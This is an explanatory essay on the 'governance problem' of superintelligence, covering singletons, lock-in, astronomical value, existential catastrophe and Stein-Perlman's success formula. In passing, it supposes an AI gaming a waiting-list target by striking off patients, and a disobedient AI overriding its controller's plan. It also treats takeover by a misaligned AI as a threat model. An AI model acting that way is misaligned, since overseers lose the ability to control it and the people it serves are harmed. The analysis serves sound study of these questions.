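# The governance problem of AI: getting whoever controls a superintelligence to use it well

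## Background: superintelligence, its controller and the long-run future

The governance problem of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practical problem of getting whoever controls a superintelligent AI to use it well, meaning nearly as well, in expectation, as wise and coordinated people could. It assumes that people have already solved the problem of building an AI that does what its controller wants. The governance problem arises because people who control such an AI might not use it to solve the problems that remain. Many people who expect superintelligence regard building an obedient AI as the whole difficulty, because they think people can then use it to solve everything else.

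### Superintelligence, controller, alignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly the level of a capable human. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take AGI to mean AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An AI could meet that definition and still be less capable than the best mathematician or the best diplomat in their own fields.

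The controller is the person, company, state or group whose instructions the superintelligence follows. In practice, the controller may be hard to identify. Candidates might include a chief executive, the engineers with access to the machines, a board that can dismiss the chief executive, and a government that can give the board orders.

Alignment, in the narrow sense that matters for the governance problem, means getting an AI to do what its controller intends. Some writers use the word more broadly, for an AI that has good values of its own. In the narrow sense, a superintelligence that faithfully helps a dictator find and jail every dissident is aligned. An AI that follows the letter of an order but not the intention behind it is misaligned. For example, if a hospital manager who wants patients treated tells an AI to shorten the waiting list, an AI that simply strikes patients off the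 list is misaligned.

This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the dangers of advanced AI includes both a takeover by a misaligned AI and a takeover by the people who control an obedient superintelligence.

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability, followed soon after by a burst of new technology. It begins once AI can do the work of human researchers, including those who improve AI. The case for expecting one rests largely on growth rates. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. This difference has little effect while AI contributes little to research. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, its growth drives the growth of the total, and research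 as a whole speeds up.

AI progress is fast because several trends multiply together. Developers have increased the computation behind notable training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, so "effective" computation, which combines the two trends, grows more than tenfold a year. Techniques that developers add after the main training, such as letting a model use tools or reason for longer, perhaps contribute another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Together, these trends amount to more than thirtyfold growth a year. These figures date from early 2025, and some are imprecise. For training computation in 2022–2024, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold growth a year.

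MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier. People, legislatures and courts would not deliberate ten times faster to match the pace of research, so a controller might have to make momentous decisions before anyone else understood the situation.

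The speed-up would be uneven, because mathematics and computer science can advance by reasoning and simulation, while drug trials would still take time. People also disagree about whether any of this is coming. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his present views. He gives more weight to the trends in computation and algorithms, while they give more to the long, stable record of economic and technical growth.

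### One power or several

If capability can rise that fast, a small lead might become a decisive one. One arrangement of power that could follow is a "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would each be a singleton. So would a world where everybody has come to hold the same values and acts on them. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

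"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is distributed among rivals. In a unipolar world, one power is far stronger than the rest. This could happen if a single company built superintelligence a year before anyone else and used it to stop the others from catching up. In a multipolar world, several powers can resist one another, as they could if the United States, China and a few companies each controlled superintelligences of similar strength. A unipolar world is already a singleton or can easily become one. A multipolar world can also become a singleton without conquest, if the rivals set up a joint authority with real power over all of them.

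In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as ruinous arms races, but there is nobody outside a singleton to correct it. A badly run state loses people to its neighbours, copies their inventions, or falls behind and reforms. Without neighbours, and with good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever, which is one form of what later writers call lock-in.

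Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. This evidence is limited to one trend on one planet, and he calls the question open, noting for instance that cryptography could make central control harder.

### Why writers look to the very long run

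Much of this literature judges a use of superintelligence by its effects over millions or billions of years. One reason is the prospect of technological maturity, which Bostrom defined in 2013 as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. If an intelligence explosion brought civilisation near that point within decades, the people who controlled AI at the time could have an outsized say in what all later technology was used for.

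The other reason is how much material such a civilisation could reach. Toby Ord calculates the limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so a signal that leaves the Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those astronomers can observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

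Ord compares the scales on which a civilisation might operate by how much power starlight provides at each. The right-hand column is calculated by division.

| Scale | Power (watts) | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

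Humanity at present controls about 12 trillion watts, less than a thousandth of even the top row.

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as much matter. They would also have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies and still be able to stop and build something when they arrived. If the expansion of space turns out not to be accelerating, the limits would have to be recalculated.

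Still, the ratios are so lopsided that even large corrections make little practical difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that if value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal society spread across the entire Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Using Ord's figures for starlight, the fraction is closer to one billionth, because the Milky Way is about twenty times as bright as the average galaxy in his count. On either estimate, if value is proportional to resources in this way, a paradise confined to the Earth would achieve a negligible fraction of the possible value.

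The same numbers also support patience. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip out of reach each year. The loss is about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% over a million years. Ord observes that a year's delay would make up for this loss if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. For a controller who cares about the total achieved across all galaxies, making the right decision therefore matters far more than acting quickly.

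A controller who cares mainly about people now alive may see things differently, since a patient with a fatal illness cannot wait a million years for a cure. Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that how we judge the long-term effects of AI policy may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to promote total well-being across all generations, without discounting for time.

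### The value assumption, and who rejects it

Astronomers can estimate quantities of matter and energy. Drawing a conclusion about value from those estimates requires assuming that a good life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, and that adding more good lives (or more of whatever else is good) makes the world better roughly in proportion. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions.

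Some people hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On these views, it is not bad for a galaxy to stay empty, because the people who might have lived there never exist to lose anything. Others think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and may see settling 20 billion galaxies mainly as a risk. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the cosmos alone.

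A further objection troubles even people sympathetic to the assumption. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed solar system of a hundred billion free and very happy people at any time, without war or poverty, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future on the largest scale and a 99.999% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that views with this consequence can seem fanatical, and that this is a reason to think value has an upper bound. But they argue that most bounded views do not avoid the demand for scale as easily as one might hope.

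A different complaint comes from the humanities. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that the technocratic outlook and narrow terms of Bostrom's work are partly why the field has paid almost no attention to the large body of research on genocide and its prevention. The complaint is partly fair as a description of the field's priorities, because most historical atrocities look small when the stakes are measured in galaxies, but it doesn't show that the stakes were miscalculated.

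The governance problem depends less on the assumption than one might think. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that people who doubt that human extinction would be very bad are still likely to count some other outcomes as catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies still has good reason to care who controls a superintelligence and what they use it for. The assumption does change the standard for success, because a peaceful and prosperous Earth that may be a full success without it may be nearly a total failure with it.

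### Catastrophe without extinction

That second, counterintuitive verdict rests on the concept of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but in *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

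Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes an overlapping category, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed. Such a world could have working machines and an enormous economy, and still be flawed because of how people use them.

Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them, and an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the types. In an enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. For example, the writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system,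 but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

The desired dystopia, a bad and permanent state of the world that most of its inhabitants want, is the type that bears most on the governance problem. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples: worlds that never recognise some key form of harm or injustice, worlds locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Bostrom has pictured the last of these as a technologically brilliant society with nobody in it whose welfare matters, though it might go on trading, inventing and building forever.

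Ord extends the idea to stagnation. If humanity could become far better than it is, then permanently locking in the present state of things would be an existential catastrophe, even if no one noticed any harm. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer right away.

Calling a world dystopian when the people in it are content requires a standard of value other than their contentment, and such standards disagree. According to the EA Forum entry, a world that gave everyone the life of today's most privileged citizens forever could count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because so much more happiness was possible. For someone who cares chiefly about suffering, Bostrom's unconscious society may not be a catastrophe. The concept of dystopia therefore cannot settle which futures are bad, but it does establish that even universal approval doesn't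 prove a controller has chosen well.

Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for cases in which most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains, so a future that lost a third of its possible value would not count. It is also hard to verify that a loss is permanent. Greaves considers an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. If existential catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, observers at the time could not be sure that one had occurred, because the regime might yet fall.

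### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, several firms say they aim to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was now aiming beyond AGI at superintelligence. Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in the autumn. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had already co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Several parties have some control over the systems such firms now run. The developer trains the model, writes the rules for its conduct, and can alter or withdraw it. Business customers and then ordinary users give it instructions within those rules. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model and discard the rules. If the weights stay private, a fairly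 small group of executives and technical staff has the most direct power over the model, subject to their boards and owners and to whatever governments can make them do. MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that companies say they want to build AGI but offer no picture of a good society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings, though he said that he, a moral philosopher, had no clue what it would look like either.

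## The problem defined, and how it differs from alignment and from Bostrom's political problem

Zach Stein-Perlman knew of no existing name for the difficulty of getting an obedient superintelligence to do what is best, and called it the "governance problem" in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, posted on the EA Forum on 28 August 2021 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The post defines it as "the practical problem of getting the controller of superintelligence to use it near-optimally". A use is near-optimal if its expected value comes close to what people would achieve if they were thoughtful, wise, coordinated and successful by their own standards.

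The comparison is with the best that people could do, not with the world before AI. A controller could cure every disease and end poverty and still fail, if much more was possible and the controller's choices had made it impossible. "Expected" means judging a use by the odds at the time of the decision, so a reckless gamble that succeeds is still a bad use.

Stein-Perlman argues that superintelligence will lead to a great future only if somebody builds it, it does what they want, and what they want is great. Alignment research is about the second condition.

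### The Earthly Utopia bargain

The post opens with an imaginary offer called Earthly Utopia. Human civilisation would last on Earth for ten billion years, and almost everyone in that time would have a better life than anyone has had so far, with discovery, freedom, beauty, deep relationships and harmony with nature. In exchange, humanity could never use resources from outside the solar system.

Stein-Perlman thinks today's elites, or almost any other group, would overwhelmingly prefer this bargain to the status quo, but that wiser versions of the same people would probably call it the greatest catastrophe ever. The second claim rests on Ord's figures for the affectable universe, because if value is proportional to resources, the bargain gives away nearly all the value. Stein-Perlman concludes that if people survive and build aligned AI, the future will almost certainly be wonderful by ordinary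 human standards, but that most such futures would still be existential catastrophes.

The post offers no survey evidence that people would accept the deal, though it seems a fair guess that they would. Their reasons are less clear. Stein-Perlman thinks they would accept because they don't think about the rest of the universe as a source of value. But someone who has considered the rest of the universe might still accept, because the status quo includes a real chance of extinction and they won't give up a guaranteed paradise for a long shot. This is the objection to fanaticism again, a disagreement about values that more information may not resolve.

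A commenter on the post doubted the scenario for a different reason. Most visions of humanity's future involve expanding into space, and people who think seriously about the very long run tend to want to make the most of it, so their faction might grow. Stein-Perlman agreed that Earthly Utopia itself won't happen, and described a more likely scenario. A state controls an aligned superintelligence, but its leaders have never heard of proposals for deciding slowly and carefully, or opponents veto them, or older rules block them. The state uses its AI for ordinary purposes, and at some point makes a choice that closes off the best futures without anyone having considered them. On whether the faction would grow, Stein-Perlman suspected that the people who then thought about the very long run were an unusual group, and that a more representative one would care less.

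Stein-Perlman's post goes too far in claiming that whether Google, the United States or North Korea builds superintelligence makes no major difference to the probability of success. Stein-Perlman's reason is that none of them currently wants what is optimal, but the conclusion follows only if all three are about equally likely to come to want it. If one controller has a 2% chance and another a 10% chance, both will probably fail, but success is five times as likely under the second. The difference between controllers would also matter enormously to anyone who had to live under them.

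Stein-Perlman has since marked the post "No longer endorsed", without saying why or which parts the label applies to. The post's definition can still be useful even if its author has abandoned the forecasts around it. But those forecasts, such as that failure is plausibly the default or that a state or group of states will very likely be the controller, deserve more caution than the post's confident tone suggests.

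### Bostrom's two problems

The closest existing idea the post mentions comes from Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development, which distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems "such that they do what their designers intend". The political problem is how to get the "individuals or institutions empowered by such AI" to use it "in ways that promote the common good".

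Bostrom separates the control problem from the political problem because one policy can affect them differently. Suppose the leading developers publish their source code and algorithms, so rivals catch up and the race tightens. If making the AI safe takes six months of work after everything else is finished, a less careful developer will overtake any that does the work. That makes the control problem worse. The effect on the political problem is mixed. A tight race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but it also makes a singleton less likely, and Bostrom thinks the lack of one might be catastrophic if technology ever makes destruction much easier than defence. Openness about a project's goals and plans looks better for both problems, since competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to neglect safety.

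Stein-Perlman prefers the governance problem to the political problem for two reasons. First, if value is close to all or nothing, the standard should be whether AI does astronomical good, because a use that merely leaves the world better off on balance is hardly better than a failure. Second, Bostrom's definitions cover human-level AI as well as superintelligence, but if superintelligence settles everything once it exists, only the use of superintelligence matters.

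The objection to Bostrom's standard applies less to his view than to his wording. The phrase "common good" doesn't rule out Earthly Utopia, which would be very good for everybody who lived in it. But Bostrom doesn't say that a net benefit is enough. When the paper gives all generations equal weight, it judges openness by the total existential risk on the path ahead. That risk includes what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, so by this standard a controller who agreed to give up the galaxies could also fail to solve the political problem. Stein-Perlman partly concedes this, guessing that Bostrom chose the simpler wording for readers outside the field.

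Dropping "the common good" also has a drawback, because the phrase implies that everyone's interests count and "near-optimal" does not. If value is proportional to resources, a controller could enslave everyone alive today, then fill the universe with the best possible lives, and still have used superintelligence near-optimally. Most people would say this controller had failed at something very important. The political problem covers that failure, while the governance problem covers it only if the moral standard behind "optimal" forbids treating people that way.

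The objection about scope is weaker. Bostrom is writing about AI that is "generally human-level or superintelligent", so his definition is broader than Stein-Perlman's only in including human-level AI, which could determine who controls superintelligence. For example, a government could use human-level AI to watch every official and army officer, cancel elections once nobody can resist, and build superintelligence five years later. It would have settled who the controller will be before building the superintelligence. Stein-Perlman believes that success or failure will mostly depend on which organisations and ideas have power just before the intelligence explosion, which is in some tension with the complaint that Bostrom's definition is too broad. Even if only the final use matters, anyone trying to influence it would have to care about the earlier systems too.

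### Nearby terms

In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe uses the word "governance" far more broadly, for a field in which the governance problem is one narrow question. The word refers descriptively to the "policies, norms, laws, and institutions that shape how AI is built and ...", and normatively to the aspiration that these lead to good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. Dafoe's usage covers a company's publication policy, a professional norm among engineers and a treaty between states, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

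Societies have always struggled to control powerful organisations such as corporations, armies and political parties. Dafoe calls this a political "control problem" and says that it remains unsolved, because the existing solutions are patchwork and sometimes fail badly, as when an army stages a coup. He expects it to become entangled with the control problem for AI, as AI makes some of these organisations more powerful. Solving the political problem would make whoever controls a superintelligence answer to somebody, but it wouldn't guarantee a near-optimal use, because a government that answers perfectly to its voters will accept Earthly Utopia if they want it.

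In 2017, four years before Stein-Perlman, Bostrom used almost the same name in a set of slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. The slides list three things people can do now to make a good outcome as likely as possible: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the "AI governance problem". They don't define the phrase, but they discuss how much developers should publish, how leading groups might pool their research, and how those groups could credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence. This is a broader subject than getting a controller to choose well, and closer to Dafoe's.

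Another related idea is the "second-level alignment problem". Stein-Perlman attributes the phrase to MacAskill but is unsure what it means. It probably comes from a Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (September 2018), in which MacAskill divides alignment into three problems. The first, the control problem, is getting an AI to do what someone wants, such as cleaning a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second is aligning AI with human values, which means finding out what a whole society wants and combining people's preferences. The third, which he calls the actual alignment problem, is working out what is right, and so where society ought to be heading.

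Later in the conversation, MacAskill uses "second level" to mean the preferences of society. If this is the phrase Stein-Perlman remembered, it refers to a different problem from the governance problem, which is closer to MacAskill's third problem. MacAskill stresses the difference between what society wants and what is right with a historical example. A few hundred years ago, the people asking what "we" wanted from a new technology would have been white men asking about white men, and an AI that faithfully carried out their wishes would have served slavery. Even his third problem is only part of the governance problem, because a philosopher who worked out exactly what was right would still have to get the controller to act on it.

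The lower boundary is blurred too. In the same interview, the host, Lucas Perry, objected that an AI can't clean a room safely without knowing a good deal about its owner's preferences, and MacAskill agreed that there is a large grey area. But the owner's love for their cat is a fact about what the owner wants, not about whether the owner wants the right things.

Some people have also defined "solving alignment" so ambitiously that it would include solving the governance problem. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith recalls getting the idea from early writing on alignment that it meant building an AI to which people would happily give almost unlimited power. Such an AI wouldn't need a wise controller. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong standard, and starts from the more modest goal of avoiding a takeover by AI that flagrantly violates human intentions and interests.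 An AI could meet that goal without settling how people should use it.

### A formula for success

Stein-Perlman puts the pieces together in a rough formula:

P(win) = P(survive until powerful AI) × P(powerful AI is aligned) × P(great use)

P means probability, and "win" means reaching a near-optimal future. The first term is the chance that humanity survives long enough to build powerful AI, the second is the chance of alignment given survival, and the third is the chance of a great use of that AI given both. The terms correspond to the problems of survival, alignment and governance.

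Suppose the three chances are 90%, 60% and 10% (these numbers are made up). Then P(win) is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, or 5.4%. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 100 suffer a catastrophe before anyone builds powerful AI, 360 get a misaligned AI, 486 get an aligned AI but don't make great use of it, and 54 win. Nearly half the worlds fail despite solving alignment, and many of those might look splendid to the people in them. Even if survival and alignment were certain, the chance of winning would be only 10%.

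Because the terms are multiplied, improving the world after aligned AI is worth more when people are more likely to get an aligned AI, as *Aligning the Aligners*, an EA Forum post, points out. In the example, raising the chance of a great use from 10% to 20% adds 5.4 percentage points to P(win). If the chance of getting an aligned AI were one in a million, the same improvement would add 0.00001 percentage points.

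A single policy can also change more than one term. Suppose that secrecy raises the chance of alignment from 60% to 70%, because it lets the leading developer pause, but also concentrates power and so cuts the chance of a great use from 10% to 8%. P(win) then falls from 5.4% to about 5.0%. The formula can represent this trade-off only if the person using it changes both numbers.

The biggest assumption is that value is all or nothing. The formula counts only wins, so it treats the 486 worlds with an aligned but poorly used AI as worth no more than the 360 with a misaligned one. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a graded version. They multiply "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future given that such a future is avoided. The table shows how grading changes the example. It gives the gain from raising each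 term by ten percentage points, as a percentage of the value of the best future, first if the 486 worlds are worth nothing and then if each is worth 30% of the best future.

| Improvement | Gain if poorly used AI yields nothing | Gain if it yields 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, 90% to 100% | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Alignment, 60% to 70% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Great use, 10% to 20% | 5.4 | 3.8 |

In the first column, progress on the governance problem is worth six times as much as the same progress on alignment. In the second, the two are nearly equal, and alignment would be worth more if the poorly used worlds were worth more than a third as much as the best. The case for putting governance first therefore depends heavily on how much worse a "pretty good" future is than the best one. These comparisons don't account for how hard each improvement would be to make.

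Stein-Perlman thinks value is close to binary. In *How binary is longterm value?*, an online discussion from 2022, one participant quotes Stein-Perlman as giving substantial probability to a future at least 99% as good as the optimal one, a stricter bar than the 90% that Moorhouse and MacAskill set for a near-best future. Another participant argues that the possible amounts of value span so many orders of magnitude that it is hard to construct a plausible forecast that isn't roughly binary, but describes one that might qualify, a smooth distribution with its middle at 10¹⁵ units of value and its 95th percentile around 10⁴². Such a distribution has no separate clusters for success and failure, and a future at the middle is almost worthless compared with one near the top but still vastly better than one with no value.

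"Dichotomy" is the research organisation Forethought's name for the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific very high value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions this claim, which it identifies as the main defence of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman's formula also needs something like Dichotomy, because without it, raising P(win) is not the same as making the future better in expectation.

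The formula also leaves out some good futures. A civilisation might decide never to build superintelligence and flourish without it, or it might build a misaligned AI whose goals happen to lead to a good outcome.

### Five test cases

The definitions give different verdicts when someone applies them to particular cases.

| Case | Does the AI do what its controller intends? | Political problem | Governance problem |
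|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel ruler has an obedient AI | Yes | Failed | Failed |
| A kind controller accepts Earthly Utopia | Yes | Solved, on an ordinary reading | Failed, if value grows with resources |
| Well-meaning controllers fight each other | Yes, in each case | Failed | Failed |
| An AI refuses a bad order | No, if the person giving the order is the controller | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| A disobedient AI happens to do good | No | Bypassed | Bypassed |

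The governance problem is easiest to see when a cruel ruler controls the AI, because the harm comes from the AI doing exactly what the ruler intends. *Alignment to Evil* observes that an organisation able to aim a superintelligence at any narrow target also chooses the target. Without a commitment to the common good, it will choose one that suits itself, and everyone else will lose out.

Stein-Perlman coined the term for the case of the kind controller. Nobody has bad intentions, the AI does what its controller intends, and people everywhere may be delighted. Stein-Perlman calls this a "pretty good" governance failure, meaning an outcome that many or most influential people want but that wiser versions of them would strongly reject. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, or who thinks value has a fairly low upper limit, can deny that anything went wrong. So judging this case a failure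 depends on a disputed theory of value in a way that judging the cruel ruler's case does not.

When several well-meaning controllers fight, it's hard to say who failed, because each wants a good future and might be acting sensibly given what it fears from the others. Stein-Perlman's definition refers to "the controller", as though there were only one, but its standard is what people would achieve if they were coordinated, and controllers who are fighting are not coordinated. The definition therefore has to apply to controllers jointly as well as individually. Stein-Perlman uses the term "accidental governance failure" for an outcome that nobody wants.

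Whether an AI that refuses a bad order counts as aligned depends on whose intentions the definition refers to. Suppose a general orders an AI to help with a coup, and it refuses because its developer trained it to refuse. By Bostrom's definition the control problem looks solved, because the AI is doing what its *designers* intended. But if the general is the controller, the same AI is misaligned in the narrow sense. The controller is the one whose instructions take priority in a conflict. If the developer's do, the developer is the controller, and the general is a user whose order the developer overruled in advance. Either way, the refusal may save lives, but it doesn't solve the governance problem, because the general still wants a coup and the future now depends on whether the developer chose its rules well and will keep choosing well.

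An AI might ignore its controller's instruction to do something mediocre and build a magnificent civilisation instead. The world would get a near-best future, but the control problem would plainly be unsolved, and the formula wouldn't count the outcome as a win because the AI was never aligned. The controller wouldn't have solved the governance problem either, because their own plan for the AI was poor and releasing an AI that might have done anything was a terrible risk at the time.

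## What counts as near-optimal use, and how narrow the target is

A controller has solved the governance problem if their use of superintelligence is close to the best possible use, so it matters how "close" is measured. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a scale and use it to argue that, unless people deliberately aim for the best future, very few of the futures they might end up with are "eutopias", their word for near-best futures.

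### Measuring a future by a gamble

On this scale, near-term extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which a guarantee of that future is as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, someone who thinks a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction values that future at 0.3.

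The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best and weighted by likelihood, so there is only a one in 10,000 chance of a better one. On a scale where that future has a value of 1, a near-best future has a value of at least 0.9 and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. The scale is linear, so value doesn't jump at either threshold, and going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

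A moral view fits on this scale only if it ranks gambles consistently, which here means satisfying four axioms from the theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.
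- **Independence:** mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that completeness is a very substantive assumption. It leaves out anyone who thinks that some futures simply can't be compared.

The scale measures how good a prospect is, not whether anyone may choose it. Someone could think a 60% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed pleasant world, and still think it very wrong for a controller to take that risk with other people's lives.

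### Common-sense utopia

The main test case is a world that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, which they compare with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. In this world, a hundred billion free and happy people live peacefully across the solar system. They can choose among many cultures, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which summarises the essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Intuition strongly favours the guarantee. By definition, anyone who trusts that intuition values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition is mistaken, partly because the description of common-sense utopia leaves open several questions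 on which a wrong answer could lose most of the value.

One question a society could get wrong is how many people there should be. Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each or a hundred trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each (these numbers are made up). On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the smaller society achieves 5 trillion units of a possible 1,000 trillion, or 0.5%. On a critical-level view, each person adds value only to the extent that their wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and any shortfall subtracts value. With a threshold of 12, the larger society scores minus 200 trillion, which is worse than an empty world, while the smaller one scores 3.8 trillion. A society that acted on the wrong view could lose nearly all the value it might have achieved, or create a world worse than an empty one. Its members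 might never notice, because a larger population needn't make the existing people better off.

The treatment of digital minds also matters, since they could greatly outnumber biological people. They suffer little in common-sense utopia, but people could still own them like any other software, which might leave them much worse off than they could have been. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its work. If switching off a digital mind kills it, and death is intrinsically bad, the harm could be enormous. But if digital minds had full rights, their population could grow so fast that they soon had most of the votes. If human values are distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear.

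People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is the quality of conscious experience. Others think it is getting what you want, or having a range of objective goods that also includes knowledge, friendship and beauty. These theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education usually improve a life according to all of them. The implications could differ sharply for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. Filling space with machines that feel permanent bliss but have no knowledge or love would waste almost everything if the objective list theory is right. But if hedonism is right, the same resources could produce far more bliss that way than by supporting lives of striving and friendship.

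Even a choice that looks technical, such as the discount rate, can have consequences this large. A government that discounts the future by 2% a year values a life a thousand years from now at about one 400-millionth of a life today, so it would willingly use up resources that later generations could have used much better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find some support for these worries in history. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and people with very different moral outlooks, from environmentalists to religious conservatives, see a moral catastrophe in the world. A confident society can plausibly overlook a great wrong, but it is less clear that such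 wrongs eliminate *most* of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that a "significant fraction" is lost according to each outlook, and several of the outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right about what the catastrophe is.

### Value as a product

A single mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future if value is a product of several factors. On this view, a civilisation that spans the universe has no value if its inhabitants have no wellbeing, because its size is multiplied by zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives.

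In the toy model, each future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of *N* factors. Every score is equally likely, and a high score on one factor gives no information about the others. The value of the future is the product of the scores:

V = U₁ × U₂ × … × U_N

Each score averages one half, so the mean value is (1/2)^N. With five factors, the mean is 1/32, or about 0.03. The probability that the product of five scores exceeds some level *x* is

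P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x.

At x = 0.48, this probability is about 0.001, so 0.48 is roughly the 99.9th percentile, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as the best feasible future in this example. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half as much, or 0.24. At x = 0.24, *t* is about 1.43 and the probability is about 0.015, so only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great. Even a future at the 75th percentile, with a value of 0.034, is worth only 7% as much as the best.

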